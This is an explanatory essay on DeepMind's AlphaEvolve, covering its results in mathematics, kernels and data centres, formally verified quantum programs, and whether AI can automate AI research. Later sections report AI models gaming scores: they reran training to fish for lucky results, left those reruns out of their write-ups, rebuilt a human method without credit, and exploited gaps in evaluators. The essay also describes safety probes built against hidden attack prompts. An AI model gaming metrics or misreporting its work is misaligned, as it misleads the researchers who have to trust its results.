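The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, most suggested by outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. For many problems, it evolved a series of search programs, each with a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, and starting from the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from a poor starting point, and later ones specialized in fine adjustments.

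Many of the improvements were small. In a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, it raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The proven upper limit is 868, so by Davis's calculation this closed 0.36% of the gap. Davis thought the two earlier papers that had reached 592 were probably more interesting mathematically, because their methods could be useful elsewhere.

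Davis's most useful criticism is that the team left out information. It published the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, but not the 37 or more on which it didn't. It also didn't say how much human time and computing each result took, or how many settings it had tried. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much of the success came from experts who knew how to set up a problem.

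In September 2025, researchers used AlphaEvolve to find finite structures that strengthen proofs in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. These proofs show that certain graph problems are hard to solve even approximately. A study with Tao, released by early November, covered 67 mathematical problems.

One of the 67 problems was the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. According to a passage quoted in a discussion archive of the Lean community (2025), AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, then proved that the construction worked and derived a formula for its size. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This result goes further than the kissing number result because it includes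 a general pattern and a proof, not just a single better example.

### Google's own systems

The practical results in the white paper came from four problems at Google. The first was assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, or the reverse, and the remaining capacity is then wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule that scores each suitable machine as

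−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the same for memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to the scheduler's other aims. The last two terms cost least when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines that the job would fill evenly.

The team evolved the rule in a simulator using past workloads, tested it on recent workloads it had not used to evolve the rule, and then deployed it in all of Google's data centres. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. The team had considered a neural network for this job but preferred a few lines of code that engineers could read and debug.

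The second problem was to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each large multiplication into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tiles that made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with months for engineers. DeepMind kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search to test the rule.

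AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel, which handles one of the main operations in a language model, by 32%, and the code around it by 15%. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, but software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

The attention kernel also shows how much AlphaEvolve depends on its evaluator. InfoQ (2026) warns that evolutionary search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. The matrix kernel avoided this risk because changing the tile size could not alter the result of a multiplication. For the attention kernel, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code, which could have introduced errors. The evaluator compared the edited code's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final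 version was correct for every possible input.

### Wider use

Davis found the Google results impressive but saw "zero evidence and little reason to expect" that AlphaEvolve would help science outside mathematics. A year later Novikov and colleagues reported several such uses. AlphaEvolve improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, and the improvement cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It helped a neural network find workable solutions to a power-grid problem over 88% of the time, up from 14%. It also suggested circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

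Davis's prediction was therefore too pessimistic, although in the first two cases scientists had already built the model that AlphaEvolve improved. Tao likewise says AlphaEvolve helps mathematicians by letting them quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and makes proofs easier to find.

Inside Google, AlphaEvolve became a regular tool for designing AI chips. It also took two days to find better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database system, it reduced the extra data written to storage by 20%.

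*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced the service in December 2025, starting with a private preview. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced the general release on 9 July 2026.

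### The matrix multiplication exponent in 2026

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme did not improve the best bound for ω, the matrix multiplication exponent. All the improvements in that bound over the previous 40 years had come from the laser method, an indirect way of designing algorithms. The latest version of the method ends in an optimization problem, in which any valid choice of parameters proves an upper bound on ω and a better choice proves a smaller one. AlphaEvolve can use this bound as a clear score.

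In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The paper lists its last author, Balog, at Google DeepMind. The researchers first rewrote the problem to run efficiently on AI chips. This let them go one level deeper in the recursion than earlier work had, raising the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. They then wrote their own optimizer using techniques from machine learning.

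This human-designed version lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimizer, with each candidate running for about five hours on one graphics chip, and brought the total improvement to about 0.000162. People therefore achieved about 60% of the gain and AlphaEvolve 40%. That split understates the human share, because AlphaEvolve was improving a program the researchers had designed for a problem they had reformulated. To certify the bound, the team converted the answer to exact fractions and checked it without rounding errors.

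The record lasted about two months. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound on ω to 2.37115924 with further optimization of the same kind. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement roughly 750 times as large as the one in August.

Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, explains that OpenAI started from identities for multiplying polynomials and proved the bound without constructing an algorithm. Pass gives an explicit algorithm, as does Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass's algorithm is far too slow to use on matrices of any realistic size. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page preprint with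 a partly machine-checked argument that the exponent, ω, is exactly 9/4. If the proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that ω is 2 is false.

Dupont and colleagues had predicted that larger improvements would probably need new mathematical ideas, and OpenAI's October proof supports that prediction. AlphaEvolve's evaluator scored only parameter choices within the laser method, so it could not reward a different approach.

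### Quantum programs with proofs

Quantum algorithms are harder for an evaluator to test, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum circuits, and quantum computers large enough to run the most useful algorithms do not exist yet. In November 2026, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues replaced the usual tests with mathematical proof in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*.

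For each problem, researchers write a Lean file that specifies what the program must do and how to measure the computation it uses. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill in the program and prove that it is correct and uses no more computation than they claim. They share results and failed approaches through a wiki and criticize each other's ideas at scheduled online conferences. Agents might cheat by weakening the statement they have to prove, so a separate program checks each submission against the original file.

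This workflow is not AlphaEvolve. All the large runs used Gemini 4 Carbon agents, and Shirobokov and colleagues contrast their approach with systems built around a single search loop. Shirobokov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Kohli co-wrote both this paper and the AlphaEvolve paper, and the new one lists all three at Google DeepMind.

The table gives the resources each program needs, measured as the number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) multiplied by the number of T gates, a particularly resource-intensive operation.

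| Problem | Previous cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing arcsin, a common subroutine | More than 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | More than 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows alpha particles | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| How a molecule responds to light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
| Energy levels of a drug-processing enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

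In the fusion problem, the agents' main idea was to represent the electrons on a grid of positions before calculating how they interact. At most two electrons can occupy the same point on the grid, so the circuit no longer has to allow for impossible arrangements. This cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. The program also uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650.

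The largest reduction was for arcsin, where formal proof contributed the least. Of the five problems, only arcsin has a useful class of circuits that an ordinary computer can check quickly. Using those checks, the agents had already reduced the figure to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times lower than before. Lean then let them use circuits outside that class, which lowered the figure by a further 11%. The fifth problem was searching a list with several queries at once, and the new programs needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than the best published methods.

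## What the work shows about AI automating AI research

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. AlphaEvolve is an early example, because it runs on Gemini and found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Faster training lets Google train a better Gemini on the same chips, and a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at searching, so it could find more savings. If each round of improvements made the next one larger or faster, the result would be recursive self-improvement.

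### How strong the loop is

Google uses AlphaEvolve's kernel rule in production, so the saving in training time is real. Better models probably also make AlphaEvolve stronger. The team's ablations support this, and Kohli explained in a Sequoia Capital interview, *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, that a model that understands code better proposes programs more likely to address the task, so the search needs fewer attempts. The evidence is weakest for the step from faster training to a better model. Novikov and colleagues report that training took less time, but not that Gemini became more capable as a result.

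They also make modest claims for the loop, saying the gains are "moderate" and the feedback loops for improving AlphaEvolve are "on the order of months". This is the closest thing to a joint view from AlphaEvolve's leaders.

The white paper also proposes a more direct route, distillation. Google would train the next Gemini on the results of AlphaEvolve's searches, so that it could produce similar answers without a long search. Novikov and colleagues expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. Distillation could matter more than the kernel, because its benefit doesn't depend on how much computing a faster program saves. But the white paper describes it as a next step and gives no results.

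### What Kohli, Fawzi and Dean have said

When Sequoia's interviewer asked whether scientific discovery was heading for a fast takeoff, Kohli replied that "we are living through the middle of it". Kohli was talking about science in general, and the main example was a case where speeding up one step left others slow. Finding the structure of a single protein sometimes took one to five years and could cost a million dollars. AlphaFold made that step almost instant, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials. Kohli said the two biggest bottlenecks were validation, which means checking a computer's answer against the real world, and making the technology easy to use.

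Fawzi told Kahn that Hiverge's system improves both machine-learning algorithms and planning algorithms, although the two are "quite different". His claim supports using algorithm discovery on AI research, but it doesn't show that the gains would build on each other.

Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, came closest to describing a loop in which AI improves the chips it runs on. In a May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, he said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chip, the TPU. He called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Dean had reviewed both the kernel and chip work for the white paper, but the only circuit change it reports is a simple one that other design software also found. His description is generous if he meant that change.

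### What a 1% saving is worth

The published figures imply that the kernel used roughly 4% to 5% of Gemini's training time. If "23% faster" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, the 1% saving in total training time puts its share at 1% ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3%. If it means that the kernel does 23% more work per second, each run takes 1/1.23 of the old time, a saving of 18.7%, and the share is about 5.3%.

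After the improvement, the kernel still takes between 3.3% and 4.3% of the original training time, so further work on it could save at most that much. Another 23% speed-up would save only about 0.8%. To keep cutting training time, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the process.

The saving also looks small beside the normal pace of progress. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that reaching a given level of ability takes about a sixth of the computing a year later. At that rate, a 1% saving is worth

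365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(6) ≈ 2 days

of progress. Doubling efficiency would take about 69 such savings, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The field as a whole doubles its efficiency in about 141 days, so AlphaEvolve would need to find a new 1% saving every two days to match it. The data-centre rule, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, would add about a day and a half, even if all of that capacity went to AI research.

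This calculation leaves out the months of engineers' time that AlphaEvolve saved, which matters because engineers have to tune kernels again for new chips. It also leaves out larger gains elsewhere, such as Klarna's doubled training speed. The May 2026 update reports that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, sped up models that predict the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. A doubling is worth 141 days on the scale above. But Google's specialists had already tuned the Gemini kernel heavily, and these companies' code probably had more room for improvement. The larger gains may therefore be a poor guide to what AlphaEvolve can still find at a leading AI laboratory.

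### Research without an evaluator

AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score each candidate, and much of AI research has no such program. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, whether an experiment tests it and what a surprising result means. Kohli said people could do the scoring in principle, but they can accurately judge only a limited number of programs.

The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies this objection to tests of AI progress. Agents now do well on research tasks with easily checked answers, which has led to speculation that recursive self-improvement is near. But those tasks leave out open-ended research. In two case studies, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

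METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar divide in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. Models did less well on tasks that needed judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

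The reply to this objection is that much AI research does have a score, such as training speed or accuracy, and that automating this part would still be valuable. METR's optimization results support that. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which models had a score to optimize and still did poorly.

Epoch asked two models to invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its main training. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the models' techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that invention. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access.

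On a generous reading, the technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People would therefore have to check every result, which reduces the time that automation saves.

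Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the human paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments, and neither model matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The test covered only one human invention. The models worked as general agents, without AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search, so the test does not show how AlphaEvolve would have done with the same computing budget. It does show that a score is not enough when a model can raise it by luck.

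### A test on safety research

Google DeepMind's safety researchers ran into the same problem with AlphaEvolve itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes take far less compute than a second language model checking every request, but they often fail on prompts much longer than those in their training data.

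AlphaEvolve started with a standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the whole prompt. A short harmful request can get lost in that average, and the standard probe missed 88% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs in one large run. Its final design missed about 5% of those attacks and cut the overall test error from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the standard probe and the best possible one.

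The researchers' own best designs did about as well as AlphaEvolve's. The probe they chose for further experiments had an error of 2.64%, and the difference from AlphaEvolve's result was not statistically significant. AlphaEvolve also independently found something close to their main idea, which was to rely on the highest-scoring parts of a prompt instead of an average. In this case, an automated search matched specialists on a real research problem but did not clearly beat them.

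It also took a lot of human work. A probe's score depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and the researchers think a large early improvement came from AlphaEvolve selecting lucky runs. They reduced this effect by training each design several times. They found that AlphaEvolve often exploited gaps in the scoring, so they usually built an evaluator, tried a small run, compared the results with measures AlphaEvolve was not optimizing, and fixed the problems before starting a larger run.

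Kramár and colleagues conclude that some AI safety research can already be automated, and recommend the method for problems that reduce to one or more numbers. Their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, although the paper does not say that Google deployed AlphaEvolve's design. The May 2026 update lists "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models" among AlphaEvolve's uses and credits several of the same researchers, including János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and Rohin Shah. The work matters to the debate about self-improvement because a tool that speeds up AI development could also speed up some safety research.

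### The cost of testing ideas

Even a perfect evaluator needs computing power. AlphaEvolve can time a kernel quickly, but testing a new training method may require a long training run. At 100 hours per candidate, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible, a search as long as the probe project's would take 250,000 hours of computing.

The probe researchers faced a version of this problem. Training on both long and short prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones alone, and they note that it would have made the AlphaEvolve search much more expensive. They instead trained on short prompts and looked for designs that would also work on long ones.

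Researchers can use less computing power by testing ideas on a small scale first, as AlphaEvolve's staged evaluators do. This works only if small tests predict the results of large ones. Greater efficiency also frees some computing power for later experiments, but a 1% saving allows only about one extra experiment for every hundred. The need for computing power does not rule out a self-improving loop, but it favours problems like the kernel, where each test needs little of it and the answer is clear.

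### Small gains and faster progress

AlphaEvolve's modest gains in 2025 may be a poor guide to AI research in 2026, because general coding agents now do much more of the work. *Automating AI Research*, published in the newsletter Import AI in May 2026, said AI could already automate "a major component of AI R&D". It cited METR's time horizons, which measure how long skilled people take on tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. By November it had reached 27 hours on METR's new set of checkable tasks.

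The most direct evidence of faster progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarizes its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It found that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

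If METR's central estimate is right, AI had raised the pace of progress by at least half, far more than AlphaEvolve's published savings could explain. But outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of it. The assessment is also about Anthropic, so it is not evidence that AlphaEvolve's loop at Google has sped up.

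Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if the work that AI doesn't speed up is a strict bottleneck. For example, if coding takes half of a research team's time, making it instantaneous could at most double the team's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The example applies the kernel calculation to a whole laboratory, and the result depends on how many tasks AI can take over. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, in six categories, and rated how far current AI automates each.

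AI still falls short on some of this work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own research and operations, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that, according to Google's model card, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached either of Google DeepMind's warning thresholds for AI research, one for accelerating it and one for automating it. FutureSearch estimates about a 30% chance of a reported crossing by late 2027.

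### Discovery Loop

On 5 August 2026 Dean left Google to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. The company aims to automate research. Dean and Vinyals had been Gemini's co-technical leads, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind shakeup*.

Discovery Loop plans to start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer, using what it automates to improve its own technology. Its systems would propose experiments, run thousands at once and learn from the results. The company expects to handle any learning loop "with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, so it depends on evaluators much as AlphaEvolve does.

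In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced in December that Discovery Loop had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet. The company had 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure. Dean wrote that its staff were at least ten times as productive per person as those he had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He did not name the metrics or say how much any of the loops had improved the company's systems.
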